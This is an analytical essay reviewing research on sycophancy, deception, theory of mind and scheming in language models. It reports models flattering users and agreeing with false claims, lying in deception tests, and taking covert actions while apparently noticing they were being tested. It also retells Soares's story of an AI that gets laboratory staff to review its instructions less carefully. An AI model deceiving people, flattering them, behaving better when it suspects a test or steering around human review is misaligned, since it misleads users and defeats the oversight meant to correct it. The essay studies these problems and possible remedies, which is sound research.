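Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide more direct evidence of a link in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They told GPT-4o to make 3,667 ChatGPT responses from 1,617 real conversations warmer while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned two Llama models, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten responses, and tested the original and warm versions of each model on general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

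The warm versions made more mistakes on all four, from 4.9 percentage points more on trivia to 8.6 more on medicine. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions, such as a user saying that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Additional errors (percentage points) |
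|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point increase, since well over half of it appeared even when the user had expressed no belief for the model to agree with. Training for warmth apparently makes models less accurate in general and also more likely to accept users' mistakes.

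Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the damage.

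Instructing three of the models to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The fine-tuning data alone can't easily explain this, which suggests that the models had already learned to associate a warm manner with lower accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People often soften the truth to be kind, so the text that models learn from may link warmth with inaccuracy. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during preference training.

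However, the researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth, along with empathy and an informal style. Validating someone's feelings is different from validating their beliefs, but a model could easily learn both from the same examples. Ordinary chat logs also probably contain few warm responses that correct the user. The experiment is strong evidence that a common way of making models warmer also makes them less accurate, but not that every way does.

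### Separate directions for agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for signs that three behaviors are separate: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise ("You are brilliant"). They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. For each behavior, they computed a direction from the difference in average activations, as Glazer and colleagues did for creativity.

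In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with cosines below 0.2 throughout.

The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the targeted behavior across layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in parentheses.

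| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

This is good evidence that praise can be separated from agreement. A developer who stops a model from flattering users should not expect it to also stop agreeing with users' mistakes.

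The table is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable. Before steering, the models agreed with practically every true claim and practically no false ones. The researchers steered toward sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement because neither could move much in the other direction. A vector that increased all agreement would have produced the same pattern. Adding it would have raised only sycophantic agreement, because agreement with true claims had no room to rise. Subtracting it would have reduced only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement had no room to fall.

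A harder test, using questions about common misconceptions, avoids this problem. Qwen3-30B initially agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its responses. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviors, and steering along the genuine direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. In longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, steering toward sycophancy made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how many times the model reversed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals). The two kinds of agreement are therefore partly separable, but these experiments mostly increased sycophancy, whereas a developer would want to remove it.

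The separate directions don't necessarily mean that sycophancy has its own machinery. Let a be a direction for agreeing with the user and t a direction for the answer being true, at right angles to each other. Sycophantic agreement would then lie roughly along a − t and genuine agreement along a + t, and the cosine between them would be

(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²).

A cosine of 0.99 means that t is only about 7% as long as a, which makes sense in early layers, before the model has computed whether the claim is true. At a cosine of 0.07, the two are almost equally long. In this interpretation, which Vennemeyer and colleagues don't test, a model has a single tendency to agree and separate information about what is true, and it is sycophantic when the tendency to agree overrides that information.

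Either way, it should be possible to reduce agreement with false claims without reducing agreement with true ones, provided the model can tell them apart. The arithmetic problems guaranteed that it could. The coffee cart is harder because the model has to work out for itself that the plan loses money. Until it does, there is no correct judgment for the tendency to agree to override.

### Traits and modes

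Sycophancy might also be a mixture of more basic traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose mixtures based on HEXACO, a model of human personality with six main traits. One combines flexibility and sentimentality with a lack of curiosity. If this were right, a developer could adjust only the traits that cause the problem.

So far they have only compared directions, in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy direction aligned most closely with extraversion and hardly at all with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. Oddly, it also aligned with honesty-humility, though people who score high on that trait tend not to flatter others. As with the film-review direction in Qwen, directions that align can have little to do with the traits they are labeled with. If extraversion does contribute to sycophancy,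 subtracting it would probably also remove the liveliness that users like.

A year later, the same researchers divided sycophancy by motive in *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026). They had Gemma 2 9B respond to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Another model, given only the responses, identified the condition correctly just 57.8% of the time, but a simple classifier with access to Gemma's activations distinguished the conditions perfectly from layer 14 onward.

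Each character had its own prompt, so the perfect score could simply reflect differences between the prompts. When the researchers removed the character prompts and used only the situations, accuracy was still 96.7%, but they acknowledge that the wording of the situations might explain this too.

All three modes shared a dominant direction and differed only in smaller components. They also relied on largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two, and none was specific to either of those. Adding eight directions for the warm mode to a neutral run recovered 86% of the change in behavior, so a developer could use these directions to make the model sycophantic. Removing a mode's directions changed the output by less than 7%, so a developer could not use them to stop the sycophancy.

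Vennemeyer and colleagues found separation between agreement and praise, two different behaviors, while Jain and colleagues found overlap between three reasons for the same behavior. These results are compatible, and together they suggest that targeting a specific behavior makes more sense than targeting a supposed motive.

### Overcorrection

A model that has learned not to agree with mistaken users may also stop agreeing with users who are right. Suppose a model agrees with 90% of correct claims and 40% of false ones, and a crude fix lowers both figures by 30 percentage points. Its sycophancy score improves from 40% to 10%. But if users are right 80% of the time, the share of claims it judges correctly falls from 84% to 66%.

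Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that indiscriminate interventions against sycophancy can also suppress warranted agreement, as happened in their own experiment. Steering models away from genuine agreement made them reject claims they could otherwise identify as true, when there was almost no sycophancy left to remove. The less sycophantic a model already is, the more a further reduction in agreement affects users who are right rather than users who are mistaken. Developers can detect the problem by testing models with equal numbers of correct and mistaken users and reporting the two results separately.

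A model can also overcorrect in tone. Jain and colleagues point out that treating all agreeable behavior as one fault risks removing politeness and cooperation. A model corrected this way could judge every claim correctly and still give the owner of the coffee cart plan a needlessly cold reply.

### Whether warmth has to bring agreement

OpenAI's later models offer some evidence that it doesn't. The *GPT-5 system card* reports significant progress in minimizing sycophancy in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a website that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for standard GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering.

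Some users found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI soon made it warmer, with phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". According to the company's announcement, which a user quoted on its forum in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had made the model warmer without making it more agreeable to users' claims. But OpenAI described the change as subtle and didn't explain in the announcement what the tests measured. A test of agreement with false claims wouldn't detect unearned praise, and the same user complained that "Great question!" now appeared in responses where it hadn't before.

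Common training methods seem to tie warmth to agreement, and the experiment with warm and cold rewriting is the best evidence of this. No comparably good evidence shows that the tie is unavoidable. Models represent praise and agreement along largely separate directions, and a model can still represent the truth internally while agreeing with a falsehood. These findings don't settle whether training can avoid the tie, because praise isn't the same as warmth, and steering a model toward praise is easier than training it to be kind and accurate in every conversation.

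Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether either would preserve both qualities. Developers could build such examples from cases like the coffee cart by writing equally warm replies to good and weak versions of the same plan and changing the endorsement to fit the numbers. A model trained on enough of these pairs could no longer use a warm tone as a cue for approval.

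## Deception and the understanding of other minds

Deception seems harder than flattery to separate from a useful skill, because lying on purpose requires the skill. In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner pointed out that a deceiver has to represent the false belief they want someone else to hold (explained in Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Psychologists call the ability to represent what others believe, including false beliefs, theory of mind. If language models rely on this ability when they deceive, removing it might stop the deception, but it would also leave them unable to teach well.

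### One false belief, three replies

Suppose Maya leaves her passport in a desk drawer, and while she is out, her brother Tom moves it to the safe. A household assistant that follows these events has to track both where the passport is (the safe) and where Maya thinks it is (the drawer).

Suppose Maya thinks her passport is in the drawer, but Tom has moved it to the safe. The assistant can teach her something by telling her where it is. If Tom took the passport to book a surprise trip for her, the assistant can be tactful and say only that it hasn't left the house. If Tom wants her to miss a flight and has told the assistant to help him, it can exploit her false belief by lying and sending her back to the drawer. All three replies depend on the difference between what Maya believes and what is true.

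Nobody can deliberately mislead Maya without some idea of what she believes, but someone can know exactly where she will look and never mislead her. It is therefore at least logically possible for a model to understand false beliefs and not lie.

However, the argument applies only to deliberate deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, although nothing in the system represents what anyone believes. A language model might similarly learn to deny wrongdoing because denials are common in its training text, and removing its theory of mind wouldn't stop those denials.

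### How models keep track of beliefs

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how three large models answer questions about beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model first gives each character, object and drink an internal label for its place in the order (first or second). At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the prompt. Attention heads match these copies to the stored ones and retrieve the drink's label, "second". The model then uses that label to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

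To test this account, they copied the model's internal state at the end of one prompt into another. In one pair of stories, the right answer was "coffee" in the original and "tea" in the other, where tea was the first drink. Copying the second story's state into the original at late layers of Llama 3 70B (after layer 56) changed the answer to "tea", as one would expect if the model had already fetched the word. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 instead produced "beer", the first drink in the original story, so at that stage the state must have contained the label "first" but not yet the word "tea". The effect was consistent across 80 pairs.

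A third lookback handles what the characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates a label for that relationship and uses it to update Bob's beliefs with what Carla did. Without that information, the right answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown".

Matching labels is useful for much more than tracking beliefs, because answering any question about a long text requires the model to find which detail belongs to which person or object. Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks are fundamental to reasoning about a prompt's contents in general.

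### Photographs and Python

A false belief and an old photograph are both representations that no longer match the world. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, whether a model uses the same attention heads for both.

In one of the belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves. A third version uses the programming language Python and involves no people. If `a` is a list, the command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy that keeps its old values when `a` changes, whereas `b = a` makes `b` another name for the same list, so `b` changes too.

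The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed in whether the representation was out of date. They copied the output of one head at a time from one prompt to the other and measured how far the model's preference moved between the old and the current answer. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mattered most for detecting the mismatch, and heads in layers 36 to 46 for retrieving the answer. Each of the model's 1,920 heads had similar importance for detecting a mismatch across tasks, with a correlation of 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

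Such correlations don't prove that the heads carry the same signal, so the researchers also steered 22 of the heads that detect mismatches in beliefs. They computed a direction for "out of date" from each task and added it to the heads' outputs. In the belief stories, the direction from beliefs changed the gap between the two answers' scores by 20.9, the one from photographs by 23.2, and the one from code by 15.6. The same directions shuffled among the heads changed the gap by less than 1.

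Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On photograph prompts, the belief direction had 68% of the photograph direction's effect, and on code prompts it had 36% of the code direction's effect. The tasks therefore share much, but not all, of their machinery. The experiment used simple stories with a single change, and Sahin and colleagues accept that the models may also have circuits specific to beliefs. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many neuroscientists take as evidence of specialized machinery.

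### What removing belief tracking would cost

If these results hold more widely, removing the machinery would impair much more than a model's social skill. A model that couldn't detect when a representation doesn't match the world would probably make mistakes about old maps, cached web pages and earlier drafts of a contract. It might also miss a common programming bug in which changing one list unexpectedly changes another. This is an inference from steering experiments on short prompts, which don't show how large the loss would be in ordinary use.

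In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to damage theory of mind in language models. They used the squared gradient of each weight to estimate how much answers to belief questions depended on it. They excluded weights that also mattered for predicting ordinary text and replaced the most sensitive of the rest with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights lowered the average score on theory-of-mind tests from 61.7% to 49.0% in Llama 3 8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% in Qwen2.5 7B. Random changes had no such effect.

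The same edits made the models worse at copying out text, and most of them did worse on a broad test of knowledge. Wu and colleagues trace this to the way the models encode word order. The edits disturbed the signals attention heads use to locate words. Models need these signals for many tasks, including following a story. Jamba, a model that doesn't encode order this way, showed no loss.

In one test, the edits improved two models' answers about false beliefs and worsened their answers about true ones. The test describes a character who sees a bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. The score of the chat version of Llama 3 8B rose from 87.5% to 96.0% when the character had only read the label, and fell from 89.5% to 66.5% when someone had told the character what was inside. The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. The edited models seem to have become more likely to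 repeat the label whatever the character knew. For each model, the researchers reported results at the amount of damage that lowered its theory-of-mind score most, which exaggerates the effect somewhat.

### Deceptive ability in successive models

If deception depends on understanding beliefs, models should become able to deceive as they get better at tracking beliefs. Early evidence fits this: Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 could understand and induce false beliefs and that earlier models could not. In one scenario, a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently pointed to another room, but a version of GPT-3 failed at even simple deceptions. Keller and Eisenmann note that the cause of the improvement is unclear, since GPT-4 was larger than its predecessors and its developers also used more data and different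 training methods.

Such tests measure a model's ability to deceive more than its tendency to do so. Shkolnikov points out that Hagendorff's prompts gave the model a goal it could achieve only by deception, so choosing the right room was like solving a puzzle. Hagendorff also found that prompts encouraging a Machiavellian attitude changed how often models deceived. If wording alone can change that rate, a model's tendency to deceive is partly separate from its ability.

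*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) provides a counterexample to steady progress. It tested successive open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI and found that reading comprehension improved without a comparable gain in theory of mind. Post-training even tended to lower accuracy on the harder belief questions.

More recent models do much better. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models with a game in which players see objects move between containers and sometimes leave the room. At the end of a round, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can tell another player something or ask a question, either of which loses half a point, or do nothing, which loses nothing. A good player informs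 a teammate who has missed a change, does nothing when the teammate already knows, and never helps an opponent. Lying to an opponent who knows the truth can also be worth the lost half point.

Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest models matched people at judging what other players knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognizing its own ignorance. When they could write out their reasoning first, the best models were nearly perfect on every task, and they often lied to opponents.

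Reasoning helped most in situations where the model should keep quiet. Models that answered immediately tended to share information whether or not it helped their team. Reasoning let the model check who knew what before it spoke, which improved both its teamwork and its deception. It would be difficult to remove that check without making the model a worse teammate. This resembles the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's argument that deception needs no machinery of its own. But lying to an opponent in a game is often fair play, so the results are weak evidence of whether the same models would deceive their users.

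### White lies

Tact requires both tracking what people believe and recognizing how the truth would affect their feelings. For *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 conversations containing white lies, such as inventing a reservation to get out of an invitation. Nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered questions about who knew what, which statements were true and why someone had lied.

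People scored above 85% on every type of question. The models tracked beliefs reasonably well, but even the best scored below 50% when they had to both recognize that a statement was false and explain the kind motive behind it. Multiple-choice questions overstated the models' ability. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but its own explanations matched the right motive only 26% to 36% of the time, depending on the scoring method. Models that reasoned before answering did not consistently do better.

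These models are old, and newer ones may well do better, but the gap still shows that representing a false belief isn't enough for understanding why people lie. The two abilities may also be partly separable, so a developer who checks only that a model can still answer questions about beliefs could miss a loss of tact.

### Whether models use what the listener knows

A model that passes every belief test could still deceive out of habit, regardless of what its listener knows. Shkolnikov tested this in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with a story about Alpha, an automated trader that has received an illegal tip. When Alpha's manager, Amy, asks about the tip, Alpha can admit or deny receiving it. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial can't fool her, while in the other she knows only what Alpha reports.

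With no money at stake, the preference for denial was higher when Amy didn't know than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. This is some of the best evidence that belief tracking contributes to deception in language models. But the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positive wording, but 8 in Gemma and 1 in Qwen with negative wording. A follow-up on the exact description of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

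Another experiment compared prompts that gave Alpha a reason to hide the tip with prompts that also told it how, by crediting the trade to public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Much of the deception in such tests may therefore come from strategies in the prompt. That would make the deception easier to remove separately, because a developer can train a model to respond differently to such prompts without changing its understanding of beliefs.

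### The missing experiment and its nearest substitute

The most informative experiment would disable the machinery for tracking beliefs and measure deception, then disable deception and measure belief tracking. Nobody seems to have published either test with a proper control. The false-belief argument predicts that disabling belief tracking would reduce both deliberate lies and helpful corrections, but that the lies could be removed while leaving belief tracking intact. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) suggests unlearning and steering as ways to keep the benefits of theory of mind without its risks, but cites no test of either for this purpose.

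The closest attempt is *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, by Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at AE Studio (2024), which adapts Hagendorff's burglar scenario. In this version, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks the model which room it is in. Pointing Bob to the room with a cheap object counts as deception.

The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom the advice was for. In one, the model recommends a room to itself, and in the other it recommends a room to Bob. Fine-tuning then reduced

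D = mean squared difference between A_self and A_other,

where A_self and A_other are the activations of one attention layer on the two prompts. A model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes advice to Bob in the same way, it should also point Bob to the right room. The table shows average results from five training runs per model. MT-Bench is a general test of conversation scored out of 10, and the last column gives accuracy at describing where Bob thinks an object is when he and the model have seen it in different places.

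| Model | Deceptive answers | MT-Bench | Understanding Bob's perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 7.26 → 7.30 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 8.81 → 8.40 | 100% → 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 8.96 → 8.50 | 100% → 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training therefore seems to have changed their disposition to deceive, while slightly reducing their general ability and leaving their understanding of Bob's perspective almost intact. The last result is surprising because the method works by blurring the difference between self and other, on which theory of mind depends. The slight drop in the largest model may be an early sign that this blurring harms theory of mind, and stronger training might increase the harm.

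There is still limited evidence that deception can be separated from the understanding of other minds. In the main test, the honest answer was always the room with the expensive object, so a model that had only learned to name that room would appear perfectly honest. All three models began with a perfect score on the perspective test, which suggests the test was so easy that a model with moderate damage to this skill could still score perfectly. The test also didn't require the models to recognize a lie or correct a misunderstanding.

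The training transferred to some new situations. In a story about a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time. In an escape-room story, Mistral's rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%. The smaller model may have learned something specific to burglars and rooms, while the larger ones may have learned something closer to honesty.

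### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for covert actions in more capable models, such as withholding or distorting information. They found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI then trained its two models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*.

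Those are reductions of about 97%, but the models may have behaved better because they noticed they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that their written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being evaluated, and that the researchers showed this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

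By a rough calculation, awareness could explain the whole drop in covert actions, from 13% to 0.4%, only if o3 suspected a test in almost every run after training. This assumes that o3 never acts covertly when it suspects a test, and that training changed only how often it suspects one. The share of runs in which o3 suspects nothing would then have to shrink by a factor of more than 30, for example from 65% to 2%. But less awareness could still hide a substantial problem. If o3 suspected a test in 80% of runs after training, all the covert actions would come from the other 20%, and the rate in those runs would be 2%, five times the published figure.

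A low rate of covert actions also doesn't show whether a model has become honest or merely worse at noticing when a false statement would succeed. Testing the model on other people's lies, for example by asking why a witness changed their story, would help tell these apart.

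## The argument that deception needs no machinery of its own

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares argues that a very capable AI could deceive people with the same general reasoning that makes it useful. Removing deception by editing a model assumes that some part of the model is responsible for it, and in such an AI developers would have nothing separate to remove. Soares wrote the post after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that simply training AI not to deceive had a decent chance of working.

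His argument has four premises:

1. Whether deceiving people would help an AI reach its goals is a fact about the world, and unless developers have been remarkably successful in shaping those goals, it would help.
2. General reasoning is good at finding advantageous facts of every kind and acting on them.
3. Training against deception creates aversions to the forms of deception that occur in training.
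4. The habits of thought that get around these aversions, such as restating a problem in abstract terms, are essential to general reasoning. Training can't remove them without crippling the AI.

If all four are true, an AI that gets better at reasoning also gets better at finding forms of deception that its aversions don't cover. Reasoning and deception would then be entangled much as in the case of Raul, where one procedure produces both a sensible inference and a fabrication.

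### Harmless habits in combination

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, so it suppresses any thought about avoiding human review. The staff cause delays by reading unusually long instructions before acting on them. Unable to think about the review, the AI treats the delays as a fault that might block the laboratory for many years. Whenever it gets close to the real cause, its aversion stops its reasoning. A general troubleshooting habit then leads it to restate the problem as a graph, a format it otherwise uses for strategy games and network routing. The aversion has never had to work on graphs. The AI finds a schedule that shortens the delays, in practice by getting the staff to check its instructions less carefully.

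Every habit in the story is useful elsewhere, and none is deceptive by itself. Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real AI to reason this way, but he claims that any set of mental tools powerful enough for hard research could also combine in some unwanted way.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (Jose, 2023) describes a real case of deception without deceptive thought. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterward. Ofria solved the problem by eliminating, in real time, any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. The case shows that selection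 can produce deceptive behavior in something that can't think, but not that general reasoning would produce it.

### The round Earth

Soares wrote a companion piece in response to a draft of Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. The piece imagines developers who don't want an AI to notice that the Earth is round. They can easily prevent this in a weak AI by training it on the writings of people who believe the Earth is flat. But a more capable AI might learn that when the midday sun is directly overhead in Syene, it still casts shadows in Alexandria. The sun's angle differs between the two cities by about 7 degrees, or a fiftieth of a circle, and from this the Greek scholar Eratosthenes worked out that the Earth's circumference is about 50 times the distance between them. The AI could do the same, and its developers couldn't prevent it without removing trigonometry or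 the ability to learn it.

They also couldn't catch the belief while it was forming. The AI would gradually learn about triangles, shadows and maps, none of which is objectionable, and could then reach the conclusion all at once by combining them. Soares thinks that advantages are like truths in that an AI can reach them in many ways, so blocking one leaves the others open. He acknowledges that he offers little defense of the analogy.

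The flat-Earth analogy gives more support to the claim that a capable AI will learn that deception can work than to the claim that it will deceive. An AI that believed the Earth was flat would make wrong predictions about eclipses and flight times, and further learning would tend to correct the error. But if an AI knows a lie would succeed and chooses not to tell it, it makes no wrong predictions, so further learning has no such error to correct.

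Soares describes two possible solutions. One is to build an AI with goals that deception wouldn't serve, so that it could apply all its intelligence to the question of whether to deceive its operators and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. He considers this as hard as fully aligning AI with human values. The other is to understand the AI's thinking well enough to notice when harmless habits start to combine into deception. That would probably require limits on the subjects it thinks about and a large staff to review each new combination. He doesn't rule this out, but it requires much more than penalizing deceptive answers in training.

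### Whether deception serves the AI's goals

Models deceive more often when they have an incentive to, but even then they often don't. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes agents in situations where honesty conflicts with another incentive, such as when a customer has a right to a refund. One model deceived in 21% of cases before any further training.

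Developers can also change whether deception pays. Suppose an AI gains g from a successful lie and loses c if someone detects it, which happens with probability d. Lying then pays only if

(1 − d) · g > d · c.

If the loss is nine times the gain g, lying is worthwhile only when the chance of detection d is below 10%. Good monitoring can therefore make Soares's first premise false in many situations, but an AI that gets better at finding unobserved opportunities lowers d and makes the premise true again. An AI that cares about honesty counts the lie itself as a loss h, whether or not anyone notices, so it lies only if g is greater than h, even when monitoring is weak.

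In the comments on the post, readers disputed whether a goal like this could survive in a capable AI. One argued that an agent can have two competing goals without either eliminating the other. For example, an agent that maximizes

log A + log B,

where A might be progress in research and B honesty, will divide a fixed amount of effort equally between them. It will never give up either one completely, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This proves that a stable balance is possible, but not that training would produce one.

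Another reader replied that training would probably give the AI a concrete goal, such as inventing a new technology, and a collection of reflexes against deception. This reader expected the AI, on reflection, to treat the reflexes as obstacles to the goal. The first reader didn't see why the goal should take priority, since the outcome might depend on which desire was stronger or came first. They disagree about what training instills, and the mathematics can't settle that.

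### Whether reasoning leads to deception

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning made models more honest, and that longer reasoning had a larger effect. One might expect the opposite if general reasoning finds and uses the advantages of deception. The paper's explanation is that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region among a model's possible answers, so a model is more easily moved off a deceptive answer than an honest one.

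In Ackerman's game, by contrast, models could benefit from lying to opponents, and the best ones often lied when they could reason first. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a model do whatever its training and the situation favor. That would leave Soares's second premise largely intact and make the argument depend more on the AI's goals.

Karnofsky and Soares debated whether an AI could do important research without dangerous habits. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a thought experiment they used. In it, developers train a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, then use a small amount of reinforcement learning to make it imitate a safety researcher called Alice. Karnofsky and Soares agree that a perfect imitation would be safe, because Alice wouldn't do anything terrible.

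Soares expects the imitation to be dangerously imperfect. To predict what Alice does at the frontier of research, the model has to learn habits such as removing obstacles, keeping options open and rethinking its aims. These habits appear throughout human writing, and a model can detect when they fail. Alice's decency is harder to learn because her behavior fits many explanations. For example, her refusal to murder a stranger to fund her research would also fit a person secretly planning to conquer the world, who would avoid the murder because it would be a bad plan. Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to do important research would be dangerous by default.

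Karnofsky thinks that a realistic amount of training might be enough to prevent obviously terrible actions, and that an AI could do excellent research while being unreflective and even silly in other ways. He proposed that Soares change his mind if AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributor to good alignment papers and no disaster followed. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AI often led interesting work in other sciences but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less hopeful that the evidence would be clear, because he and others disagree about which alignment research is good.

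A reply to Karnofsky's post describes one of these habits. When researchers can't get what they wanted, they ask why they wanted it and how else they could get it. An AI that asks this about a safety instruction it can't follow as written will tend to look for loopholes. The commenter still gives the argument much less weight than Soares does.

### Whether an aversion can cover the idea of deceiving

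Soares compares trained aversions with human ones. Someone who could never stab a hundred civilians might still drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands, because the aversion responds to the stabbing and not to the deaths. He expects an AI's aversion to deception to fail in the same way when the AI represents a plan abstractly.

One reader suggested making the AI's aversion to deception apply to itself, so that looking for ways to get the benefits of deception without technically deceiving would also count as deceptive. The AI wouldn't search for a workaround, but it might still stumble on one. If each plan had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a workaround, an AI that made 10,000 plans would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. But an AI with a general aversion to deception would have a reason to report the accident when it noticed, whereas the AI in the story would carry on.

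Readers also disagreed about whether training can teach a model what deception is. One argued that deception has an irregular boundary and no precise definition, so any realistic set of examples would leave gaps. Another pointed out that poetry has no precise definition either, yet models learned to write it. The reply was that a slightly wrong idea of poetry does no harm, while a small gap in an AI's idea of deception could be disastrous.

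Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organization, raised a different objection, telling Soares that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly propose training it to report its internal reasoning faithfully. Soares answered that some researchers at major companies did seem to propose simple penalties for deception. He also thought that shallow training in faithful reporting would have the same weakness, since an AI can understand its own reasoning without caring about reporting it.

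OpenAI has since trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report when it has broken instructions or cut corners, as *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes. On tests unlike the training data, the confessions were usually accurate, and most of the errors came from honest confusion. This is encouraging, but it answers Soares's argument only if the model also confesses when it has a strong reason to hide something.

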